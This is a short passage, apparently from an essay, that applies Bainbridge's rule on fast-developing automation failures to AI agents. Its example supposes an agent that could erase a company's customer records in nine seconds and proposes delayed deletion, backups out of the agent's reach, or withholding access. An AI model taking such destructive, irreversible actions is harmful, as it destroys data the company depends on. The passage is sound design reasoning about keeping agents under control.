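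Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She gave a pressurised-water nuclear reactor as an example. She also recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where the process can safely wait several minutes, she thought a person could shut it down.

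Engineers can often change a software system so that people have time to respond when it fails. If an agent can erase all of a company's customer records in nine seconds, the company can delay permanent deletion for two days or keep a copy that the agent can't reach. If neither is possible, Bainbridge's rule implies that the company should not give the agent access to those records.
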